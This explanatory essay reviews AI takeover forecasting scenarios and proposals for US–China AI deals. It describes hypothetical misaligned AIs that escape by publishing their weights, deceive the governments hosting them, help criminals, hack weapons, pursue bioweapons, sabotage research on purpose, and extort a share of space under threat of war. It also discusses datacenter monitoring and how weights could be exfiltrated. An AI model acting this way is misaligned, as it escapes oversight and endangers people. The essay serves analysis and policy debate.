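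### The government backs Elaris, and Agent-4 looks for hosts

By early November, China has the best AI in the world for the first time, and American officials don't know why. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, because tests suggest that Agent-3 is misaligned too, while Elara-3 looks more trustworthy every week. OpenBrain is the leading American company, and in AI 2027 the leader gets the other companies' chips instead of losing its own. After the sale, Elaris has more than 300,000 automated researchers improving Elara-3 and spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control.

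On November 5, Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States will soon dominate the world with superintelligence, that Agent-4 can help them resist, and that they can switch it off whenever they like. Governments without a strong AI of their own have the most reason to accept.

The United States threatens any country that runs Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers other countries a share in 15% of America's AI compute, on which they can run Elara-3. In return, they must let American auditors check their large datacenters for Agent-4. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, also get votes on the most important decisions about American AI. These allies accept quickly. More than a dozen countries refuse because the offer would leave them dependent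 on the United States, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan.

Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, which makes it more useful to its host governments because they use it to fight crime. As tension grows, many countries let it control weapons, and it hacks into other countries' weapons. Deep-2 gains similar influence in China. The two AIs also work towards biological weapons, but they still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. That chance will soon fall, because the United States has far more compute and is using it to improve Elara-3.

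On December 4, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. Iran demands that the United States halt its AI development, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained its lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to take the threats seriously, because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't start a war big enough to let them take over, so they contact Elara-3 to propose a deal.

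### When a deal is better than a war

Humans keep Earth, and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

The deal gives three-quarters of space to two AIs with a 10% chance of victory. That seems odd, but it makes more sense if the two sides want different things. Suppose, for illustration, that humans value the Earth at 90 and all of space at 10, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 care only about space. If the AIs win a war, humans lose everything.

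| Outcome | Value to humans | Share of space the two AIs can expect |
|---|---|---|
| War | At most 90 (a 90% chance of keeping 100) | 10% |
| The deal | 92.5 (the Earth and a quarter of space) | 75% |
| The US ignores the threats and the AIs do nothing | Close to 100 | Close to zero |

Both sides do better with the deal than with a war, even before counting the people a war would kill, but the same is true of many other deals. On these numbers, the AIs should accept any share above 10%, and humans could give up nearly all of space and still do better than by fighting. Veld puts the split so far in the AIs' favour for two reasons. Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would cause. Like the people it serves, it also prefers a small but certain share to a gamble, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble.

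The exact figures remain hard to justify. *StanislavKrym's Shortform* objects that if humans and Deep-2 could each destroy the other, they should get half each unless Agent-4 intervened. To get more, the two AIs would have to commit in advance to destroying the world if they didn't receive it. Elara-3 could also try to divide them by offering Agent-4 30% of space to abandon Deep-2. That would be more than Agent-4 gets in the deal and might leave humans with far more than 25%. Deep-2 could make a counteroffer, and either AI might still start a war alone, but Veld doesn't explain why Elara-3 never tries this.

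The last row of the table is the best outcome for humans, so they should make a deal only if they believe the threat. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to reveal weapons they had been hiding. Veld replied that the two AIs would strike immediately if they got no deal, leaving Elara-3 little time to use what it had learned. They lose almost nothing by striking, because Elara-3 will soon be too strong for them if they wait. This makes the threat believable, but their bargaining power will not last long. Kokotajlo thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war.

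### How the AIs can trust one another

The October alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-1 also has a commitment problem, because each would like to cooperate only until it could seize power alone. They solve it by depending on each other, with Agent-4 needing DeepCent's chips and Deep-1 needing Agent-4's ability to keep up with American AI.

A reader asked why Deep-1 would take such a risk with a more capable AI, and Veld replied by describing its other options. Deep-1 could study Agent-4's weights, but that would be slow, and copying abilities from them might alter its own goals. It could use Agent-4 as a researcher, but Agent-4 would understand what was happening and deliberately do poor work. Agent-4 could also escape elsewhere, so it could insist on a full partnership or nothing. Deep-1 was protected because DeepCent's staff trusted it more than Agent-4 and would probably shut Agent-4 down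 if Deep-1 asked. Veld accepted that a slower merger would have been more rational and said he had made it abrupt partly to keep the story short.

Writers on AI disagree about whether such alliances are realistic. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the idea that humans could control several superhuman AIs by setting them against one another, and considers it plausible that AIs could come to trust one another by inspecting each other's code. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, thinks cooperation between AIs looks difficult and infeasible. Deep-1's trouble understanding Agent-4's weights supports Gatlen's view, since an AI can't easily check a partner whose workings it can't read. An alliance based on mutual dependence doesn't require such a check, but it works only while neither AI can win alone.

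By December that condition no longer holds, because Elara-3 could become superintelligent and defeat the other two. The AIs therefore design Consensus-1, as in AI 2027. The public knows it will enforce an arms control treaty, but only the AIs and the most senior American officials know it will also divide up space.

The AIs need nearly a year to make enough of the special chips that run Consensus-1. In January 2028, the countries that signed the treaty shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them. Before the treaty, AI companies used 13% of that compute to serve customers, so even if customers get all of the remaining 10%, they lose nearly a quarter of their supply. The economy suffers badly. The United States also watches for hidden laboratories where Agent-4 might be making more biological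 weapons.

Undeclared chips are another danger. Intelligence agencies hope to keep them below 5% of all AI compute. A hidden project of that size would have half as many chips as all the legal datacenters together, and its chips would still have their fast connections. Inspectors later install monitoring devices, and datacenters gradually reopen. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress replaces the ban.

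### What an aligned AI adds, and what humans can still do

Elara-3 advises the American government honestly, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 mislead the governments that rely on them. Elara-3 reports the secret negotiations to the White House, but the other two tell their host governments only about the treaty. Elara-3 also gives the United States a safer model to offer countries that might otherwise run Agent-4.

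An aligned AI also has disadvantages in a contest. Veld argues that it waits for human approval and avoids causing harm, while a misaligned one can break laws, lie and attack wherever attack is easier than defence. In the December talks, Elara-3's concern for human life makes it willing to concede more. But its account of events is true, so it doesn't have to keep a false story consistent, and it can get more compute from people who believe it. American chips eventually make up for Agent-4's head start.

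The humans' power comes mainly from controlling computers. The American and Chinese governments can both shut Agent-4 down in their own datacenters, and Deep-1 can use Agent-4 only because DeepCent's staff allow it. Inspectors can enter datacenters and cut cables. Neither misaligned AI manages to break into any country's nuclear command systems. But governments also use this power against one another. More than a dozen governments keep Agent-4 running because they fear the United States, and the White House doesn't tell Beijing what Deep-2 has agreed to. Once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, governments can no longer bargain by threatening to switch the AIs off.

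### How the outcomes differ from AI 2027

| | AI 2027, racing ending | AI 2027, slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Loses control to AI and dies with everyone else | Leads a world government and gets most of space | Leads a world government and shares a quarter of space with its allies |
| Beijing | Loses control to AI and dies with everyone else | Its government falls around 2030 | Its government falls in later decades |
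| Misaligned AIs | A compromise between their goals controls everything | Agent-4 is gone, and DeepCent-2 gets a small share of space | Deep-2 and Agent-4 get three-quarters of space |

The closer race gives the United States an alternative to Agent-4, because another company already has a safer model. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has to build one after the shutdown. Competition also leads companies to release powerful models earlier, and the hospital deaths that follow make the public and the government more alert by October.

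Humans lose most of space because Agent-4 resists. Without Agent-4, Deep-1 would probably have to bargain alone and from a weak position, as DeepCent-2 does in AI 2027. Agent-4's spread to other countries also depends on Veld's assumption that AIs are very persuasive. Beijing does no better than in the slowdown ending because its own AI again betrays it in a secret agreement.

A closer race could easily have made things worse. Veld accepts that close rivals give companies more reason to neglect safety, but he gave this little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. In his story both rivals spend more than that, and the more careful one happens to succeed. He attributes this partly to being more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project team. One commenter suggested writing a separate scenario for each real company that might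 lead, since they behave differently, which would show how much the result depends on which company gets furthest with alignment.

Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending. He tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries' interests, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects something real or his own lack of imagination. The similarity is weak evidence that such races tend to end this way, because he took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and worked with two of its authors. He also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed and led to a world war, and he chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to work out.

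### Objections and replies

Several readers doubted that governments would behave as the story describes. One expected the public to forget four hospital deaths within days and politicians to care only when it was too late. Veld agreed on the AI Futures Project's blog that this was plausible, but noted that the strongest measures in the story come from the president, whose defence and intelligence officials tend to see such dangers before the public does. Another reader asked on the same blog whether a merger of two leading AI companies would break antitrust law. The story doesn't mention antitrust law, though a government as alarmed as this one might well allow the merger.

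It is also unclear why other countries would trust a treaty in which the United States gives up its advantage. Veld expected them to be suspicious but to sign anyway, since otherwise they would face either American superintelligence or war. He added that all the AIs would urge them to sign and would be extremely persuasive. This explains how the treaty could come about, but it also means most governments agree to it under the influence of AIs that are deceiving them.

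A third group of objections concerned chips. One reader thought countries would destroy chip factories to slow their rivals, and StanislavKrym complained that the story ignores the possibility of an earlier war over Taiwan. Veld considered an attack on Taiwan plausible and had thought of writing a separate scenario about it. He expected governments to prefer cyberattacks that damage chips, because bombing factories would provoke a much stronger reaction. In a longer draft, he had estimated that these cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10%. The first reader thought attacks could do far more, since attackers could also target power supplies and employees.

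On LessWrong, a commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* asked what it would mean for an AI to own a share of space. Another answered that Consensus-1 would stop anyone from taking more than their share, using a robotic police force if necessary. On this view, ownership is only what Consensus-1 is willing to enforce, so it depends on Consensus-1 staying impartial.

A reader who signed as Ariadne doubted that it would. Ariadne argued that Consensus-1 would have to manage far more than human leaders could check, so the leaders could only approve its decisions. It might then decide that they were the greatest threat to stability and let them believe they were still in charge. Veld answered many of the comments but had not answered this one by the end of March 2026.

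Another of Veld's replies strengthens Ariadne's case. When a reader suggested that slight misalignment might be harmless, he wrote that a superintelligence with even slightly different goals would probably disempower humans. Consensus-1 is more powerful than the three AIs that design it, and even they are not entirely sure they have given it the goals they agreed on. Two of the three AIs are misaligned, so humans have to rely on Elara-3 to understand Consensus-1 and tell them the truth about it.

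## A scenario in which China comes out ahead

China wins in one of the two endings of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, whereas the United States ends up leading a world government in both AI 2027's slowdown ending and Veld's scenario. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027 and forecast its compute, posted the story on LessWrong in November 2025. He wrote it in three days, calls it his "mainline" scenario and says he did little research for it. Its decisive events happen between 2033 and 2035, six or seven years later than AI 2027's, and China uses the extra time to build the industries it lacks in 2027.

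### Slower AI and a stronger China

Unlike OpenBrain in AI 2027, which keeps its best models for its own research, the American companies in Dean's story sell theirs, because user feedback has become the data they need most. By late 2028 the four largest earn a combined $1 trillion a year from AI, about 1% of the world economy. AI speeds up progress at these companies much less than in AI 2027, by only 40% in 2030, because it is hard to train models cheaply on long, complicated coding tasks. The superhuman coder arrives in January 2033 instead of March 2027.

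China's main weakness is lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. Dean estimates that in 2023 its machines were about 15 years behind those of the Dutch company ASML. In the story, China makes the same progress at least twice as fast as ASML did, because it can take apart ASML's machines, hire its former staff and hack its computers. It also triples its chip subsidies in late 2026, to $120 billion a year. Two Chinese lithography projects each spend more than $10 billion a year, so within 18 months their combined spending reaches $30 billion, the amount ASML spent on research from 2000 to 2024.

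| Date | China | The United States and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Mass-produces chips as good as American ones of 2020 | Far ahead in chips |
| 2028 | About five times ahead in energy and robots | AI companies build more new compute abroad than at home |
| Early 2031 | Makes half as much AI compute as the Western supply chain, up from a tenth six years earlier | Still make better chips |
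| Early 2032 | 200 million robots | 40 million robots |
| Early 2034 | Takes the lead in producing AI compute | Production has grown fourfold since 2031, against eightfold in China |

American companies build abroad because they can't get enough power at home. Earlier policies against solar and wind have held back construction, gas turbines take two to three years to arrive, and China controls much of the supply chain for solar panels. The foreign sites are also easier for Chinese spies to get into.

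Robots help China build chip factories and then work in them. By 2032 both countries have spent about $400 billion on robots, but a robot costs $2,000 in China and $10,000 in the United States. Chips are also cheaper in China. In 2034 an American AI company pays $2,500 for the equivalent of an H100, while a Chinese company pays $500. The United States spends two to three times as much on chips, so at these prices China gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as many.

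Much of that advantage comes from American profit margins. Only $1,000 of the $2,500 is manufacturing cost. If Washington made suppliers sell at cost, the same spending would buy the United States at least as many chips as China gets, provided its suppliers could make them. The president in AI 2027 uses emergency powers to move compute between companies, so it is odd that nobody in this scenario tries something similar.

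### An American superintelligence that tires of humans

The story splits in January 2033, depending on how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the fast branch it takes less than eight months, and an American company gets there first. The company knows its latest model is misaligned but still gets useful research from it, including a new kind of algorithm that needs only a thousandth of the data. It spends about two months working out how to teach the next model to love humans, then starts training in July, partly because it fears that competitors have the same algorithm.

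The new AI does love humans, much as a child loves toys. Thanks to it, people no longer have to die of disease or old age. Then it gets bored and leaves for space, where it converts whole galaxies into machinery for simulating whatever satisfies it. About a century later it converts Earth too. Dean calls this ending weak and includes Kokotajlo's objection that nothing in it explains why the AI gets bored. Kokotajlo suggested instead that the AIs would develop a culture of their own, living through a century of experience in less than a year, and that their values would change as they did. Partway through, they would realize their values were changing and decide not to tell anyone.

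### The United States attacks as it falls behind

In the slow branch, AIs learn on the job and pool what they learn, so widespread use matters even more. In Dean's scenario, the two governments hold a summit in late 2033 and agree to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing so.

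By late 2034, American leaders expect to lose the race and take less care to hide their sabotage. Their cyberattacks succeed for a few months, until China finds many of the backdoors in its datacenters. China then blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its spies, who have infiltrated American AI companies more deeply than American spies have infiltrated Chinese ones. The blockade cuts the US supply of new chips by 40%, even though much chip production has already moved to the United States. China fully automates AI research first, and by April 2035 its AIs are better at it than any human.

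The United States is now only four months behind, but that is a large gap in ability. It attacks datacenters from inside China with smuggled drones and military robots, but China still finishes training a superintelligence in June. Chinese leaders put the new AI in charge of nearly a billion robots, and the number of robots, drones and chips then doubles every month. The United States threatens kinetic strikes, but China already has air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the Americans surrender. Dean's summary calls this a drone and robot war, but the full text describes raids, sabotage and threats, with no battle between armies.

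The Americans act on a commitment problem that China also faces in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but there China holds back. Neither scenario explains why the two governments would respond so differently.

In the scenario, China's AI is aligned because its basic design has changed so little in ten years that safety research from that period still applies. Developers can detect scheming during training and correct it. China also devotes about half its AI research effort to alignment for two months before the final training run. Dean warns readers not to conclude that China is better at controlling AI. He thinks a fast takeoff (the climb from automated research to superintelligence) favours the United States, which starts with more compute, and also makes control harder. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up and gives whoever is ahead time to solve alignment.

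### What China does with its victory

The Chinese superintelligence proposes a plan that it thinks best captures its creators' values, and China expands into space. In Dean's summary, China takes 95% of the galaxies and donates 5% to the rest of the world's population, but in the full story the shares are 90% and 10%. Other countries, including the United States, keep their land. Earth becomes a museum, and China makes Mars habitable.

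China's galaxies follow a vision based on Confucianism and Daoism, with a personality cult around the supreme leader, the Politburo and the researchers who built the AI. People mostly live as they like. An AI police force bans slavery, torture and dangerous acts such as building a rival superintelligence. The same basic rules apply in the donated galaxies.

Some American commanders, company leaders and others whom the AI judges to have acted recklessly or immorally get no share of the galaxies. They may still live as long as they want, have children and use resources on the scale of one solar system.

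Dean tentatively considers this the most likely way China would use such power. He reports that Kokotajlo finds the ending "plausible and maybe the modal outcome" and the thing to hope for, but that Kokotajlo is also "quite worried about much worse outcomes". Dean agrees, though he argues that expecting a much worse ending probably means believing that China's leaders value suffering for its own sake. However, leaders who only wanted to stay in power could also bring about a much worse ending, by forbidding dissent forever or keeping every galaxy for themselves.

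One reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* thought China won too easily. Missile defences can't stop a nuclear weapon hidden in a shipping container, or an engineered disease. The United States could threaten to use such weapons and gain time to finish its own superintelligence. The reader compared this with 1994, when the United States chose not to attack North Korea because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. North Korea later built nuclear weapons. China's AI might find a defence against every such threat, but the story mentions only defences against missiles.

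### The case for an American lead

The AI Futures Project had argued earlier in 2025 that the United States would stay ahead. *Why America Wins* bases this argument on compute. It estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without export controls, and spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. China can partly make up for this by gathering its chips in one project, which would have about 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. These figures assume that the United States keeps enforcing its controls badly and that China centralizes almost everything by 2027. The gap would be wider if enforcement improved or China centralized less.

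The AI Futures Project gives little weight to China's larger pool of researchers, because useful ideas leak between countries and researchers need chips to test them. In its model, a thousand times as much talent speeds up research only 25 times, so it says a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". But if every doubling of talent helped equally, twice the talent would speed up research about 1.4 times, and four times the talent about 1.9 times. The true effect might be smaller, because the model's extra researchers are also as good as the best humans, but it would still be considerable next to a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times.

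But *Why America Wins* covers only the next few years. If superintelligence doesn't arrive until the 2030s, the AI Futures Project writes, "then we agree China will be in a strong position". In a comment on another post, Dean gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI after 2030. The two pieces therefore differ mainly in which future they describe.

| | *Why America Wins* | Dean's slow branch |
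|---|---|---|
| Decisive period | 2027–2028 | 2033–2035 |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About nine months in AI 2027 | 29 months, including delays from sabotage |
| What limits progress | Chips | Data from users, then chips and robots |
| China makes advanced chips in quantity | Early 2030s, or late 2030s if the US enforces its controls well | 2031 |
| Power | No serious obstacle | Holds the US back |

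China comes out ahead only if the takeoff starts late and lasts a long time. In the fast branch, the United States still wins in 2033 because the race ends before China passes it in chip production.

The scenario also depends on China's new lithography machines arriving on time. Dean now thinks this part of his story happens too fast, closer to his 30th percentile than his median. In 2031 China makes half as much compute as the West. Its output then doubles every year while Western output grows by a factor of 1.6, so China catches up in about three years. If the machines came two years later and the gap stayed at two to one until then, China would catch up in 2036, a year after the story ends.

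### Chips, power and robots in 2026

Evidence from 2026 gives mixed support for the story's account of China's chip industry. According to a Chinese report summarized in ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), Chinese makers of the most advanced lithography machines were ten years behind ASML in February, and the gap was narrowing. Dean has China 13 years behind in late 2027, so the real companies would be ahead of his timeline. But he counts from mass production, and a company can have a working machine years before mass-producing it.

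The story pays little attention to memory, which has become a serious obstacle for China. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume. The largest, CXMT, is well funded, with a profit of $19.6 billion in nine months, and is building factories that could double its capacity.

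The memory shortage has also made Chinese AI chips more expensive, whereas in Dean's story cheap chips put China ahead. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), a Russian article based on Reuters reporting, says prices rose by 20–50% in two months.

Beijing's effort to replace American chips is further along. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia slips* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate China's AI server market. Huawei plans to release a new generation of chips every year until 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training, and Huawei's better chips will help only if it can make enough of them.

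The spending gap is close to what both pieces assume. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He also said the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones.

A lack of electricity has not yet stopped American companies from building the world's largest AI datacenter, and one reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* doubted that it ever would. A chip that costs $20,000 and draws a kilowatt needs about $500 of solar panels and $3,600 of batteries to run almost around the clock in Texas. Another reader accepted the arithmetic but replied that American rules often block new power plants. The argument that power costs little compared with chips would also weaken if chips became cheaper. At Dean's 2034 price of $2,500, the panels and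 batteries would cost more than the chip unless they became cheaper too or the chip used much less power.

Dean's robot forecast starts from about 300,000 installed in China in 2024 and reaches 100 million a year in 2032. Output has to double every year for eight years, reaching about 1.2 million in 2026. Prices also have to fall by 90% while the robots progress from repeating fixed movements to doing household chores and construction work. This is probably the scenario's least certain industrial forecast, and China's lead in chip production depends on it.

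The slow branch also requires China to use AI more widely than the United States does. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* supports this with examples such as DeepSeek's expansion to 260 Chinese hospitals. But in *THE 2028 CHINESE INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, Chen, an investor based in China, describes AI as spreading more slowly there, partly because so much of the economy is offline and lacks standard business software.

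China could also gain ground without an industry like the one Dean describes. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic warns of an authoritarian triumph "on the back of American compute". Anthropic has an interest in export controls because it competes with Chinese developers, but the route it describes depends on American policy and wouldn't take until the 2030s.

### How the scenarios portray Chinese leaders

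In AI 2027, the General Secretary acts only once he fears that China is losing, and in the end China's own AI betrays his government. In Dean's scenario, the Politburo also worries about falling behind and is unsure what to do, but it settles on a patient industrial strategy and wins. Chinese leaders in both scenarios mostly react to what Americans do.

Chinese companies and the Chinese public have little influence in either story. This is partly a choice of method. Dean advises scenario writers to focus mostly on companies when writing about the United States and mostly on the leadership when writing about China, unless they know China well. This advice allows for writers' limited knowledge, but following it makes China look more united than it is. In 2026, for example, the government wants developers to use Chinese chips, but many still train on Nvidia's.

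The premise that both governments are racing to AGI is also disputed. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions Washington's belief that the first to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage. If Chinese leaders don't share that belief, they have much less reason to steal models or threaten war than the leaders in these scenarios do.

### AI 2027 in Chinese-language media

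Chinese articles on AI 2027 appeared within a day of its release, and many left China out. jeanne_ and eeeee examined nine items, mostly from the first few days, in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. An article carried by Sina Finance and the state-run outlet The Paper reproduced the scenario's timeline but omitted the events involving China. A video site showed a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander but cut it off before the part about the race. The original AI 2027 website, which describes the fall of the Chinese government, remained accessible in China.

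Comments on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were franker. Some users called AI 2027 half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to China's role as the antagonist. In the scenario, China "wakes up" to AI in mid-2026, and a blogger on Tencent News asked whether it hadn't already done so.

A larger study published a year later, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), covers 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays. More than 20 discussed AI 2027, and their total readership was probably over a million. About 60% of those mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing. Across all four essays, 85% of the sources took no position on the content. The study attributes the omissions mainly to writers and editors, because the originals are freely available and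 some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry.

Many Chinese readers have therefore encountered AI 2027 mainly as a warning about losing control of AI. AI Frontiers cites research showing that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and bring them into rulemaking. This research makes it more plausible that Chinese safety researchers could persuade the General Secretary to seek a pause, as they do in AI 2027.

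## AI 2040: a negotiated slowdown

In *AI 2027*, China asks for a pause and the United States refuses. In *AI 2040*, the two governments agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation written as a story, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project released it on July 9, 2026 and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote the scenario with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

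The story assumes that the American government follows the plan's recommendations. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that every other government is supposed to act as it really might, which includes working against the United States when it has a reason to. The story can therefore help show whether the plan would work once an American president adopted it, but it gives no reason to expect that one will.

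### From 2027 to the deal

In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act and other modest reforms, but the companies keep racing. The next year AI dominates the presidential election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if current trends slowed, AI companies could be the largest in the world by then and spend more on datacenters than the United States spends on its military. The unnamed winner of the election carries out the policy he or she campaigned on.

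By this time, a series of shocks has convinced American officials that they are losing control of events. Alexander calls these shocks "Mythos moments", after a powerful Anthropic model of 2026. Officials also believe that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. In about 2029, the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. As in AI 2027, China's leaders worry about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. In this scenario, however, American leaders also fear the technology enough to give up their lead.

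The United States also gives up its companies' research secrets and lets Chinese companies catch up. China has to admit American auditors to its datacenters and chip factories. Both governments lose the freedom to develop advanced AI in secret or at their own pace.

Later, other countries that have major AI programmes or help make chips also join. They accept the rules in return for datacenters on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI creates. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so the United States and China still make the main decisions.

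The date of the deal matters because a hidden project becomes much more dangerous once AI can speed up research. *Additional research for Plan A* puts the start of the deal about a year before AI automates coding in the story. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop, so engineers would have to start by 2027 or 2028. Even that may be too late, because Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in his own story. Larsen's median for superintelligence is 2030, the date the story uses.

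### Plans A, B, C, D and S

During the 2028 campaign, the candidates debate five plans. The table lists them from fastest to slowest, as Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety, but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back against its will | No |
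| A | Develops AI slowly and openly, with each country checking the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

Plan C can't gain much time, because the American lead is about six months by Kokotajlo's estimate. Plan B gains more by slowing China too. Its mildest form is strict export controls, a stronger one adds cyber sabotage, and the most extreme includes kinetic strikes.

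Plan B has the most direct risk of war, since China could retaliate. Plans C and D are also dangerous because China would fall behind. Kokotajlo ranks another world war third among the problems he associates with superintelligence, after loss of control and concentration of power. He thinks China and Russia might fear that the United States would use superintelligence to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. Under Plans A and S, the main risk of war comes from the deal collapsing or one country catching the other cheating.

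The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but considers every alternative worse. Together, these estimates give only about a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe.

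### The terms of the deal

The deal is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Its main terms are as follows:

1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. The two governments tell them to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.
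2. **Existing chips.** Most are in datacenters too large to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. **Monitored sites.** The governments move the chips to licensed datacenters called "whitesites". Each country's auditors make sure that the other's monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. Auditors could also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.
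4. **Open research.** Companies publish what they do in the datacenters where they train models and conduct research. Datacenters that serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.
5. **A shared ceiling.** Companies may train models up to a set level of capability. Both governments raise this ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
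6. **Destructible datacenters.** If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the datacenters that the other has built since it began.

The deal bans secret research on advanced AI and attempts to let AI improve itself as fast as it can. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba can still train models below the ceiling and sell access to them. 80,000 Hours reports that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter.

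Publishing the research lets outside experts see whether a company is breaking the rules, and gives alignment researchers much better information. If a company began training models to reason in a form that people can't read, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, other researchers could object before it went further. They might also discover that a chatbot with 100 million users had been trained to favour a political candidate. Companies in other countries could use the published methods to catch up, so no single company or government would control all the best AI.

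Weights remain secret, and guards look for storage devices on people who enter or leave the datacenters. According to Alexander, the outside connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Sending 3 terabytes, the size of Agent-2's weights, over 20 years works out to about 5 kilobytes a second, or some 800 words of text. A datacenter that serves millions of users has to send far more than that, so it would need another way to stop someone from hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic.

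Open research also makes espionage less valuable, since most of the methods would already be public. Stolen weights would still be useful to a country that wanted to run a model without inspectors watching, but only if it also had enough undeclared chips.

### If the deal collapses

The deal lets companies keep adding compute, which makes it more dangerous if the deal later collapses. After a few years, the world might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this compute "dry tinder" because a government that left the deal could use it to race much faster than before.

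Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. Suppose it would take a year to get from fully automated research to superintelligence with the compute available at the start of the deal. With ten times as much compute it would take four months, and with 100 times as much it would take five or six weeks, which would leave other governments very little time to respond.

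AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new datacenters, or build its own new datacenters where the other could easily destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might put some in Mongolia, and China might put some in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose their new datacenters and return to the compute they had at the start. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this arrangement, but that leaving it out would be riskier.

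"Superintelligence Strategy" also relies on the threat of destroying a rival's datacenters, but in its proposal a government would have to decide for itself when a project had become too dangerous. Under Plan A, the countries agree on the targets in advance, and attacking them is less likely to kill people. This arrangement also eases the commitment problem, because neither country can spend years building up compute under the deal and then use it to win a race.

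However, destroying the datacenters would restore only the balance of compute. Both countries would keep what they had learned from several years of open research and could train much better models on their old chips, so a new race would begin closer to superintelligence. China would have learned American methods, and the United States would still have more of the chips that existed before the deal. Canada and Mongolia would also have to accept that a foreign power might destroy a datacenter on their territory. The switches also create a risk, because a hacker or a misaligned AI that gained control of them could do enormous damage.

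As an example of how the deal could collapse, Kokotajlo describes a conflict over Taiwan that leads both countries to stop sharing information. Neither could then be sure that the other had not begun to race. The shared ceiling gives China less reason to attack TSMC's factories, since China is no longer falling behind, but the political reasons for an invasion remain.

### The 2030s

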